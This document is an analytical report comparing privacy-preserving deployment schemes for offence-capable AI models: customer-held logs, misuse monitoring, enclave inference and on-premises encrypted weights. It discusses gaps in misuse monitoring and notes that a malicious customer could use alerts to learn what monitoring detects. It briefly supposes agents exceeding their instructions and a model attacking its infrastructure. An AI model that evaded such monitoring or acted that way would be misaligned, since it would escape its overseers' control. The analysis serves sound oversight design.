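CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under the June rule because of privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR is probably a minor obstacle for a team scanning source code. It protects personal data, which most code does not contain, and it allows companies to store such data for a limited time if they have a lawful reason. Contracts and industry rules are more likely to prevent adoption.

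Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* is milder. It acknowledges that many customers found the models "difficult to use" with retention and explains their reasons in more detail. A company that gives its data to another vendor may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They wanted their own trained and cleared staff to review any flagged text.

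Several large banks objected to the provider keeping a month of their text and letting its staff read some of it. They did not object to hosted access itself, since they were already using hosted models for security work.

OpenAI answered these objections first, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August. It remarked that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. It had consulted more than 100 customers by then, so it had probably started work before OpenAI's announcement.

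### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

If a bank scans its code with Fable 5.2 under Anthropic's system, classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The prompts and answers then go to storage, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, in the bank's own cloud account. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The bank can encrypt the logs with its own keys, decide who may open them and record every access.

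Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen logins, and agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When they find a worrying pattern, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can download it or feed it into the software that collects alerts from its other systems. The team then looks up the original text in its own logs and decides what to do, without an Anthropic employee having to review the case.

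On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and all the data stays within the cloud company's environment. A bank that already keeps its code with Amazon could therefore use the model without another company holding its data.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the logs. This bill should be small. In the earlier example of a bank's scan, 10,000 agents each submit 1.64 million tokens, which would produce about 66 gigabytes of logs, assuming four bytes per token and a full record of every request. At typical cloud prices, that might cost about $10 if the monitoring software reads everything once, while the scan itself could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

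Staff time will cost much more. The customer now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank has a team for this, but a small hospital may have nobody who can tell an authorised test from an intrusion.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta. It works on Anthropic's own platform, including the version sold through Amazon Web Services, and on Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Customers must qualify, and those who do can use Fable with ordinary zero retention for internal work during the transition.

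### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system also lets the customer hold the text, but it stores less text and reports more to the provider about what it finds. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) outlines the system, and *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consulting firm Convective, summarises OpenAI's technical instructions.

The software saves an interaction only if a safety classifier flags it or a sampling rule selects it. It encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer is not allowed to set the storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the records.

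Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer can investigate the alert using its own records and may send OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal.

The selected records could be very sensitive for a security team, because a classifier that detects cyberattacks will probably flag requests to write exploits but not requests to tidy up a configuration file. The records may therefore cover a small part of the scan but include many of its most dangerous findings. Under the older form of zero retention, this collection would not have existed unless the customer had made it.

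OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers customers to an appendix in that paper. Convective reports that OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September. The documentation lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing as a current option that requires OpenAI's approval.

It also describes two ways a customer can lose zero retention for particular models. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff may not read them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that text. OpenAI reserves this second option for investigating or preventing severe risks. It has to notify the customer in writing before using either.

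According to OpenAI's documentation, zero retention also excludes its hosted agents and its batch service, which processes many requests together. A team that wants zero retention therefore has to run the agent software itself and send the model individual requests. This suits teams that already keep the test container on their own machines.

### Whether the schemes reach the least restricted models

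Zero retention on Fable may be of little help to a security team that needs working exploits, because Fable's safeguards restrict that kind of work. Such a team needs Mythos or one of OpenAI's permissive models.

Anthropic's temporary offer of zero retention applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not to Mythos. All three Mythos versions remain on the covered list, with 30-day retention for customers who do not already have an exemption. CX Today therefore overstates the change in its headline, which says that Anthropic has dropped the requirement for Mythos.

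It is less clear whether a Mythos customer without an exemption can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic presents the system as a solution for "Mythos-class" models, a term that includes Fable. The financial technology company FIS, which tests Anthropic's models on its own systems through Project Glasswing, said the new safeguards would expand that work and keep the retained data in FIS's own account.

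The Cyber Verification Program requires human review by default, which conflicts with the fully automated review that is one of the main attractions of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Because log storage and automated review are separate options, Anthropic could let a Mythos customer store its own logs while still requiring human review of warnings. That would satisfy a bank concerned mainly with who holds the logs, but not one whose rules forbid outsiders from reading the text.

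OpenAI's rules are clearer, because they allow GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention if the customer uses Private Safety Processing. Few small organisations are likely to get all the necessary approvals, but those that do can hold the logs themselves when using OpenAI's specialised cyber model as well as its more restricted ones.

Neither scheme helps a team that is not allowed to send its code to an outside cloud. The logs are stored in the customer's cloud account, usually in a data centre owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the model runs on another company's machines.

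### What the provider's software can still read

Anthropic claims that its system offers "complete privacy", equal to zero retention. This is reasonable as a description of what Anthropic's staff can see, but too strong for what happens to the code. The Stack notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Convective makes a similar point about OpenAI, whose promise concerns its "personnel" and still allows automated systems to process the text.

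The provider's systems process the code in readable form at least twice. The model needs readable code to find flaws, as it did under the old zero-retention contracts. The monitoring software then has to read the stored records, so the customer must let it decrypt them. The customer's key protects the logs from a thief who copies the storage or an employee who tries to browse them. It gives much less protection if an intruder takes control of the monitoring software, or if a faulty update makes that software write the decrypted text elsewhere.

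Even with zero retention, the cache of processed text can stay for up to 24 hours, in encrypted form, on the machines that run the model, according to OpenAI's documentation. A security team has a financial reason to accept this, because the cache makes long scans affordable.

A bank's audit logs can show when the monitoring software opened a record, and its access rules can block everyone else, but the bank cannot see what the software does with the text after reading it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, takes a similar view of OpenAI's design in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He considers the design entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but thinks verification is the hard part. OpenAI's separate Private Inference service, which runs models inside enclaves, addresses this problem more directly.

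Customer-held logs still reduce the risk considerably compared with the June rule. If Anthropic stored a month of text from many banks, a single break-in could expose the flaws of all of them. With separate stores and separate keys, a thief would have to attack each bank or compromise the monitoring software while it was reading. A court order served on Anthropic would also produce less, because Anthropic would no longer hold last month's conversations. But each bank would have to protect an archive of its own weaknesses, which would not exist under zero retention.

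### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer wants to stop the misuse. If a thief has stolen a bank engineer's login, or an agent has broken into a database without permission, the bank has good reason to act. It may also act faster than the provider could, because its staff know which tests they have authorised and can quickly dismiss alerts about their own red team.

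An alert is less useful if the person who receives it is responsible for the misuse. A large company can reduce this risk by sending alerts about its red team to a separate department. In a small security firm, the same person may run the tests and read the alerts. If the whole company is a front for attackers, it could use the alerts to learn which behaviour the monitoring detects.

OpenAI's design handles this better in one respect, because OpenAI also learns the category and severity of each alert and can restrict the account without the customer's agreement. But it has to decide without seeing the text, and a label such as "exploit development" would fit both a criminal and a bank testing its own software. A bank that OpenAI blocks by mistake can appeal, but its most convincing evidence may be the confidential text that the bank adopted the system to protect.

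Anthropic has published less about what it learns from a Safety Case. It tells customers who use the temporary zero-retention offer that its live classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all their traffic, and that it may withdraw the offer in response to misuse. These measures would help against a customer whose individual requests are plainly harmful, but less against attacks in which each request looks harmless, which were Anthropic's reason for keeping logs. If alerts about such attacks go only to the customer, a malicious customer can ignore them.

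Neither design is obviously suited to detecting an attack that uses accounts at several organisations. Anthropic originally argued that it needed to compare activity across accounts, and it can presumably do so within one customer's logs. To connect one customer's activity with another's, its software would have to compare records from separate stores or keep some information about each customer outside those stores. Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. The providers could keep labels or statistical summaries instead of text, but they would then miss some attacks, and the data they kept might reveal a little about each customer's work.

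Vetting therefore remains important. Both companies offer zero retention only to customers they have approved, which should exclude many of the throwaway accounts attackers use, but not a real company with a dishonest employee.

### Who has taken it up

Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important to the global financial system. It also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America. The centre said eight of its members helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data.

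This consultation is good evidence of demand but not of adoption, because the system was not yet available when Anthropic published its customers' endorsements in September. Wells Fargo was pleased that "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". The payments company Stripe and the coding company Cognition described what the safeguards would let them do later. Anthropic also chose which statements to publish, so they cannot show how many of the other companies were dissatisfied.

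Cisco expressed support for the November beta. Its engineer Omar Santos told Pogorelec's publication that this balance between control and safety was critical to wider adoption in security-sensitive organisations, but he did not say that Cisco had started using the system.

There is less public evidence for OpenAI's scheme. Its August preview mentions early customers testing Private Safety Processing. In a version of the OpenAI announcement for Bosnian readers, Sunil Agrawal, the security chief of the workplace search company Glean, welcomed OpenAI's promises on training and retention but did not claim to have used the new system.

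## Hosted models that run inside enclaves: OpenAI's Private Inference and its forerunners

A bank that stores its own logs still has to let the provider's software read its code, and the bank cannot see what that software does with it. OpenAI's Private Inference goes further by running the model inside enclaves. If it works as intended, OpenAI's staff cannot read prompts or answers, even while the model is processing them.

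### What OpenAI has announced

OpenAI presented Private Inference on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference. It is one of two parts of Private Intelligence, a package for businesses. The other is zero data retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system of customer-held records. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, lists Private Intelligence among 25 launches. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of customers.

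According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), isolated hardware processes prompts and answers in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The hardware decrypts the text inside a protected area and encrypts it again before it leaves. It has to do this because a model works by multiplying numbers, which the chip must be able to read. The article's claim that the text stays encrypted during processing is therefore slightly too strong.

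OpenAI's product page lists the service as an alpha, an early test version, with no price yet, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). Customers can register for a preview through the API. As of 26 November, OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works technically, who the pilot customers are or when it will launch, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026). Shekar, who leads the project at OpenAI, wrote that the company was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity so that it could expand.

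None of these reports names a model. Faisal mentions only OpenAI's most powerful models, so it is unclear whether the pilot includes GPT-6 Cyber or only models that refuse much security work. The enclaves also may not protect OpenAI's other products. At the same conference, OpenAI launched Codex Security Cloud, which continuously scans code repositories in the cloud and prepares tested fixes, but 凤凰网 lists it separately from Private Intelligence.

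### What the hardware protects

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program. Cloud companies usually run each customer's software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, and the program that manages these virtual machines can read the memory of all of them. In an enclave, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that never leave the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Intel and AMD sell processors that can do this.

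Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover GPUs too. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. The GPU sets aside a region of its own memory, and hardware firewalls stop the host computer from reading it. The processor's enclave encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it inside the protected region. The processor and the GPU also have to switch off their debugging tools, which an operator could otherwise use to see the protected data.

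### One request from start to finish

OpenAI has not published its own sequence of steps, but *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that serves the same purpose using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. For example, a bank's agent could send this system a file of payment code.

The server starts first. As it loads each piece of software, the hardware computes a hash, a short number that would change completely if even one byte of the software changed. It combines the hashes in order, so that after each new component the running value becomes

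new value = H(old value, H(component)),

where H is the hash function. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component, from the firmware to the program that runs the model. The enclave also generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and puts the public key into its attestation.

The processor and the GPU then each sign a statement of what they are running, using keys that trace back to their manufacturers. A verification service independent of the model's host checks both statements and combines them into one signed token. The token is good evidence that genuine chips are running software with this measurement, and that the public key belongs to that enclave. But this evidence depends on the manufacturers, because a fake enclave could produce a token that looks valid if somebody stole a signing key or found a serious flaw in the chip.

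Before sending any code, the bank's software checks the token's signature, compares the measurement with a value the provider has published, and confirms that the public key matches. A matching measurement shows that the server is running the published version, but not that this version is safe. The check also gives little assurance if the bank runs it with client software from the provider that it has never inspected. A careful bank would write the client software itself or have someone review it.

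The two sides next agree on a session key using elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. The enclave has a secret number *n*, the bank's software picks a secret number *c*, and both know a public point *G* on an elliptic curve. The enclave's public key is *nG*, the bank sends *cG*, and each side can compute *ncG*, from which it derives the session key. An eavesdropper who sees *nG* and *cG* cannot feasibly work out *ncG*. The server's operator cannot substitute its own key, because the hardware has signed the enclave's key as part of the attestation.

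*OpenPcc* keeps the enclave's key pair for as long as the server runs. This saves work, but if the private key leaked, someone who had recorded earlier traffic could decrypt all of it. With shorter-lived keys, a leak would expose less traffic.

The bank's software can now encrypt the payment code and send it. A gateway forwards the message to the right server without being able to read it, and the enclave decrypts it and runs the model. The encryption hides the code from everyone in between, but it doesn't hide who sent the message, when, or how long it is. Once the code is decrypted, the bank depends entirely on what the enclave's software does with it, and a program that logged every prompt could still have a valid attestation.

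Finally, the enclave encrypts the answer and returns it. OpenPcc's server erases the prompt and the model's working data before the answer leaves. The bank cannot observe the erasure, so it has to rely on somebody having read the code that does it, and on the measurement to show that the server is running that code.

### What Apple, Anthropic and others let outsiders check

Someone outside the provider must therefore be able to inspect the software. The most thorough way is a reproducible build, in which the provider publishes its source code and build instructions, and anyone can rebuild the program and get the same measurement. A weaker way is to publish only the finished program, which experts can reverse-engineer, but this is slower and they may miss things.

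The provider also needs a public log of every version of the program it runs, which nobody can edit later. Otherwise, it could publish a harmless version for researchers and run a different one for a particular bank. If the bank's software accepts only versions in the log, a provider that wanted to spy on the bank would have to leave a permanent public record of the version it used.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, brought much of this to consumers. When a request to Apple's AI features is too demanding for a phone, Private Cloud Compute handles it on servers with Apple's own chips and a security design similar to the iPhone's. Apple publishes the server software in a public log but releases only part of the source code and build process. It also sends requests through a relay run by another company, so someone who breaks into a server still cannot tell whose request it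 is processing.

The main weakness of Private Cloud Compute is that Apple makes the chips, runs the servers and issues the certificates used to verify them. Attestation normally gives a customer a second party to rely on if the provider is dishonest or an intruder has taken over its systems, but here the customer has only Apple to rely on.

In June 2025 Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a white paper that sets out principles for a design that could use other companies' hardware. Such a system can protect the customer's data, the model's weights, or both. Under these principles, the owner of whatever is protected should be able to confirm which program handles it and where that program sends it, but the paper lists this check as optional for customers' data. Without the check, the data may still be confidential, but the customer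 has to trust the model's owner as well as the company that runs the servers.

A cloud company could use enclaves to convince Anthropic that nobody is copying its weights, but a bank using the model would gain almost nothing, because its code would still go into a program that only Anthropic has inspected. A provider can truthfully advertise confidential computing whether the enclave protects the model's weights or the customer's code, so a security team has to ask whose secrets it protects and who has inspected the software.

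Google followed with Private AI Compute in 2025, and Meta runs a similar system, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The table below compares the published designs. Most of its entries come from *OpenPcc*, which reviewed what each organisation had made public.

| System | Can outsiders inspect the finished software? | Can they rebuild it from source? | Who vouches for the hardware? |
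|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Yes, through a public log | Only in part | Apple |
| Google Private AI Compute | No | No | Google, at least for its own AI chips |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | No, they published only a paper | No | The chip maker or cloud company |
| OpenPcc | Yes | Yes | Intel and Nvidia |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

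*OpenPcc* gives its own system full marks on all seven of its criteria, so its comparison is not neutral. Its scores also contradict its text in two places. It gives Google full marks for separating the operator from whoever vouches for the hardware, but criticises Google in the text for combining them. It gives Anthropic no credit for attestation, although in the text it includes Anthropic among the companies whose designs provide it. Its findings about published software are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a company has released its code.

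OpenAI's remark about acquiring capacity suggests that it is buying or renting hardware from other companies, in which case it may avoid Apple's problem. It is harder to guess how much of its software OpenAI will publish. The code that runs a frontier model efficiently is a trade secret, so OpenAI may prefer to let an outside firm audit it privately. Amazon set a precedent when it had a third party check its claim, which outsiders would have found hard to verify, that its own operators cannot get into its Nitro servers. Such an audit is useful to a bank only if the auditor names the exact measurement it examined, because otherwise the bank cannot tell whether it is using the version that was audited.

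### Checking for misuse inside the enclave

If nobody at OpenAI can read the prompts, someone who steals a bank's login could use the model to attack other companies without staff seeing it. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, argued in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk listed by USENIX, that providers can both prevent misuse and protect customers' data. The talk proposed using encryption, enclaves and attestation to support strong safety checks without giving staff routine access to the data.

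The simplest approach is to run the misuse classifier in the enclave beside the model. The classifier reads the decrypted prompt and answer, blocks a request if necessary, and sends only a short verdict outside the enclave. The enclave's measurement also covers the classifier, so the provider cannot secretly replace it with one that copies the text.

A fixed format for verdicts limits what even a faulty classifier could reveal. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity. If there were 16 categories and 4 levels of severity, each alert could carry one of 64 values, or 6 bits, which is less than a single character of source code. The bank would need to know only that the surrounding software lets nothing else out, not how the classifier makes its decisions, so the provider could keep the classifier secret from attackers who might study it.

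Checks across many sessions are harder because someone has to keep the earlier text. The customer could store it encrypted and release the key only to monitoring software with an approved measurement. This would address the main weakness of customer-held logs. OpenAI described Private Safety Processing in August without mentioning enclaves, so customers should ask whether the monitoring will run in one.

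Even if the provider couldn't read the requests, it would know which account sent each one, when, and roughly how long it was. It could also count blocked requests and notice a sudden jump in traffic. Apple's relay would remove some of this information, which would be a mistake for an offence-capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their permissive models to customers they have vetted, and they cannot enforce that if requests are anonymous. A bank scanning its own software usually doesn't need to hide its identity, only what it sends.

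Tetali also named trust boundaries, operational trade-offs, appeals, incidents and software updates as unsolved problems with these designs. Each would affect a security team.

The trust boundary separates the parts of the system that may handle readable text from those that may not. In OpenPcc, it closely surrounds the server that runs the model, but an AI agent does much of its work elsewhere, running programs, searching the web and calling other services. If the bank runs the agent software on its own machines, most of that activity stays there. If OpenAI runs it, every tool that receives a piece of the code needs its own protection, and one ordinary error log outside the enclave could expose code despite the other protections.

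Appeals against a block are difficult because the provider never had the text of the conversation. Suppose OpenAI blocks a bank for developing exploits, and the bank sends in the conversation to show that it was testing its own server. OpenAI cannot tell whether the bank has edited it. The enclave could solve this by signing a hash of each exchange and giving the bank the signature, which the bank could later use to prove that the text was genuine. As with customer-held logs, the bank would still have to reveal confidential code to make its case, so the two sides might need an independent reviewer whom both accept.

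Incidents are difficult to investigate for a similar reason. When an ordinary service fails, engineers look at its memory and logs, but an enclave blocks access to both. If a scan starts returning nonsense, OpenAI may have to ask the bank for examples or try to reproduce the fault with invented data. It would have the same trouble if the model misbehaved, for instance by attacking the infrastructure around it. Automatic monitors inside the enclave could stop the task, but engineers would have to investigate it using records the bank had kept.

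Every software update changes the measurement. A bank could approve each new version before using it, but its scans would stop whenever OpenAI updated its servers, perhaps several times a week. It could instead accept any version that OpenAI signs, which is convenient but gives OpenAI back much of the power that attestation was supposed to remove. Accepting any version in a public log is a reasonable compromise. The bank should also reject old versions with known flaws, since an out-of-date enclave can still produce a valid attestation.

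Urgent fixes make this harder. After the June order, Anthropic could install its new classifier for every customer at once. With enclaves, a customer that insisted on reviewing the new version first would either lose access during the review or continue with the weaker safeguard.

### How much slower and dearer it is

Attestation and encryption appear to add little time to each request. *OpenPcc* ran Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on an H100 and found that the time its own software added was less than 10% of the time the GPU spent running the model. Full attestation takes longer, but the client can reuse a recent result, which brings the average down to a few milliseconds per request.

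Those measurements exclude, by design, any slowdown from the enclave hardware, so they do not show how much slower a model runs this way overall. Google Cloud, which rents out servers with enclave-capable GPUs, advertises "minimal performance impact" for them. This is plausible for a model that fits on one GPU, because most of the hardware's extra work occurs when data crosses between the processor and the GPU. The weights take up many gigabytes but cross only once, when the server starts, and the 80,000 tokens of a long agent conversation come to only about 320 kilobytes.

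Results for Llama-3 8B may not apply to a frontier model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 13 H100s, which would constantly exchange intermediate results. The connections between the GPUs would also need protection, which their paper leaves out of scope.

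Erasing data could be the bigger cost for code scanning. A server that erases everything after each request, as OpenPcc's does, cannot offer the caching that cut one agent's input cost from about $13 to $1 in the earlier example. Without caching, input for 10,000 agents would cost about $131,000 instead of about $10,000.

The designers had a reason to erase the cache. *OpenPcc* cites research showing that an attacker who obtains the cached data can reconstruct the prompt, and that caches shared between users can leak one user's prompt to another. A provider could instead keep a separate cache for each customer inside the enclave and delete it when the scan ends. That would preserve most of the saving, but the bank's code would stay on the server for hours instead of seconds. OpenAI's caching policy may affect a security team's bill more than any slowdown of the chips.

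### Why computing on encrypted data cannot replace enclaves yet

Enclaves make customers rely on chip makers. Homomorphic encryption can in principle remove that dependence, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. In a simple version, the provider combines E(a) and E(b), the encrypted forms of two numbers, into E(a + b) without learning a, b or their sum. Only the customer can decrypt the answer. A language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a provider could run one this way on any hardware without being able to read the prompt.

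Homomorphic encryption is slow. THOR, a system that Moon and colleagues published in 2025, generates about 0.2 tokens per second on a GPU, according to *OpenPcc*. At that rate, rewriting a 500-line file with corrections, about 5,000 tokens, would take about seven hours. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6 Astra produces 300 tokens per second, 凤凰网 reports, so it would take about 17 seconds. The real gap is probably wider, because Astra is almost certainly far larger than any model researchers have run under homomorphic encryption.

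Another approach, multi-party computation, splits the data among several servers so that none can read it alone. It works only if the servers' owners do not collude. SPRINT, a 2026 system that combines this approach with random noise, also requires the provider to retrain the model before using it.

Even if homomorphic encryption were fast, it would prevent the provider of an offence-capable model from seeing when its misuse classifier flags a prompt. The classifier could run on the encrypted prompt, but its verdict would also be encrypted, and only the customer could decrypt it. An enclave can keep the code secret and still alert the provider to suspected misuse.

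### Is it good enough for confidential code?

For a team that is already allowed to use hosted models, enclaves would be a clear improvement. The provider keeps the weights, so the customer has no copy to lose. The bank's code, and the list of unpatched flaws that the model finds in it, would be readable only inside the enclave and at the bank. To read either, a dishonest employee at OpenAI or its cloud partner would have to break the hardware's protections or get a bad version of the software past outside inspection.

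Enclaves could also keep the bank's data from being disclosed in lawsuits against the provider. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. A provider that cannot read its customers' text and keeps none of it has nothing comparable to hand over. A court or government could order it to start recording, but the changed software would have a new measurement, and a bank that checked measurements carefully would notice before sending anything more.

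All of this depends on what OpenAI allows customers to verify. If it publishes its software or has a credible outsider audit each version, Private Inference will be easier to audit than any other hosted option for offence-capable models. If it publishes only a measurement, a bank will know that every server runs the same program but not what the program does. That still gives the bank some protection against tampering by a single employee, but little against OpenAI's own decisions.

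There is little evidence of adoption yet. Apple, Google and Meta have shown that enclaves can serve large numbers of consumers, and businesses can already rent the hardware. Google Cloud quotes one customer, Vertebrae, which processes confidential work discussions and chose Google's servers because both the processor and the GPU can attest to what they are running. But OpenAI has not named its pilot customers, and none of these examples involves a security team scanning code for flaws.

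The option also doesn't help teams whose rules forbid code to leave their premises. Many contracts ban sending source code to an outside company, even if that company cannot read it. Some lawyers might accept that encrypted code in an enclave has not been disclosed, since the customer controls who can decrypt it. Others would point out that the model has to decrypt it on someone else's machine. A bank could ask its clients and regulators to change the rules, but that might take too long to justify for a scan.

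A model hosted in an enclave can't be used from an air-gapped network, because the agent cannot reach the enclave and the customer's software cannot fetch a fresh attestation to check. A power company that keeps its control software on such a network can use a strong model only if somebody brings the weights inside.

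## Encrypted weights on the customer's own machines: NVIDIA's 2026 reference design

NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs that run most large models, has published a design for running a closed model on the customer's premises without giving the customer a readable copy. The weights arrive encrypted, and only an enclave on the customer's server can receive the key. NVIDIA offers a version for virtual machines, last updated on 1 June 2026, and one that works on the same principle for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across groups of servers.

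The design aims to keep both the provider's weights and the customer's data secret. NVIDIA says that hosted access protects only the weights and open weights protect only the data, while confidential computing on the customer's machines protects both. A security team could then use the model to scan code that is not allowed to leave its premises. The design leaves it to the provider to prevent misuse of the model.

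### How the enclave gets the key

Suppose a provider agreed to install its model at a bank. The provider would first build and sign a disk image for a virtual machine, containing an operating system and the program that runs the model. It would encrypt the weights and write a policy listing the exact software and hardware states in which an enclave may decrypt them. The bank could then copy the encrypted files to its servers, but it couldn't use them without the key.

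A key-release service holds the key. When the bank starts the virtual machine, the processor and GPU produce an attestation, as they would in a hosted enclave. The service releases the key to the bank's server only if the attestation satisfies the provider's policy. The provider is therefore checking the bank's server, whereas with a hosted enclave the bank checks the provider's server before sending its code.

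The service sends a random number that the hardware must include in its evidence, so nobody can reuse evidence from an earlier check. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the service withholds the key if the evidence is out of date, the firmware or software differs from the approved version, or a security feature is off. If the evidence passes these checks, the service sends the key over an encrypted channel to the enclave, which decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

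From then on, the bank's agent works much as it would with a hosted model, except that its requests cross only the bank's own network. The list of unpatched flaws also stays in the building. The bank's administrators can switch the server on and off, but they cannot log in to the virtual machine or read its memory with their usual tools.

### Who controls the keys, the logs and the off switch

Control is split between the provider and the customer, and the split changes if the site has no outside connection.

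| | Who controls it | What changes on an air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for releasing the key | Provider | The key service has to run inside the site |
| Software around the model | Provider builds it, customer runs it | Somebody has to carry in each update |
| Prompts, answers and logs | Customer | Nothing can reach the provider over a network |
| Power and network | Customer | There is no outside traffic to control |
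| Stopping the model | Either | The provider cannot withdraw the key remotely |

NVIDIA tested the design with software from Fortanix, a key-management vendor. Fortanix can run the key service itself or supply it for the customer's site. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the provider sets the rules for the key even when the customer runs the machines. Jaiswal (2026), writing for Fortanix in *The On-Premises AI Dilemma*, says the keys stay in the provider's sole custody, inside a hardware vault that the customer's staff cannot open.

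NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not protect against, so it matters a great deal who administers this service. If the bank's own staff ran it without supervision, the provider would be trusting the same people the encryption was meant to keep from seeing the weights.

The provider gets no prompts, answers or operating data unless the customer allows it. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends leaving payload logging, the recording of prompts and answers, off by default. The bank's security systems still record every attestation and key release, with the time, the software version and the reason for any refusal. An auditor could use these records to confirm which version was running on a given day, but would need the agent's own logs to see what the bank had asked the model to do.

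A firmware update can leave the bank temporarily unable to use the model. If the bank installs an urgent patch on a Friday evening, the patch changes the server's attestation, and after the restart the key service will not unlock the weights until somebody has reviewed and registered the new version. The bank's emergency procedures let it restart or replace the virtual machine, but not bypass this check. A bank that wants to scan at weekends would need an agreement about who approves patches and how fast.

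The provider can stop the model by disabling its key. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, decryption should then fail the next time the virtual machine or the model starts. A model that is already running has its weights in memory, so it might continue until that restart unless the provider's software regularly checks that it is still authorised to run. Anthropic was able to switch off its hosted models immediately in June, but with this design a provider might have to wait for customers to restart their servers. The provider would still have more control than if customers held a readable copy of the weights.

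### What the bank has to take on trust

The bank also takes a risk by letting a sealed program into its network. Security teams normally inspect what runs on their servers, but here they cannot look inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that the company running the hardware cannot assume a model owner's software is harmless. The software might contain malicious code or try to break out of its virtual machine.

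Jaiswal makes the same point about data, noting that a customer cannot verify whether the provider's software secretly sends prompts back to the provider. Jaiswal claims that attestation prevents this as well. As with a hosted enclave, that is true only if someone the bank trusts has examined the software. NVIDIA's more careful threat model lists a malicious image from the provider as outside its protection.

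NVIDIA says the two sides normally don't need to read each other's source code. For sensitive installations, it suggests source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds. A bank scanning its payment system would have good reason to ask for one of these. The chips are harder to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an independent study from July 2025, had to use scattered information to reconstruct how the GPU's protection works, because it found few public specifications.

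But the bank can use its own firewall, a safeguard it lacks with a hosted enclave. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists outgoing connections only to the key service, to the store that holds the encrypted files, and to NVIDIA for the data needed to check attestations. The bank can block everything else. A program that leaks the code would then have to hide it in one of those connections, and on an air-gapped network the program would have nowhere to send the code.

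### Running it without an outside connection

An air-gapped site needs more preparation. Before starting the model, staff have to copy in the NVIDIA reference data that the key service uses to check whether a GPU's attestation is genuine. They also need the key service itself, the encrypted weights and a way to bring in updates that complies with the site's rules on removable drives.

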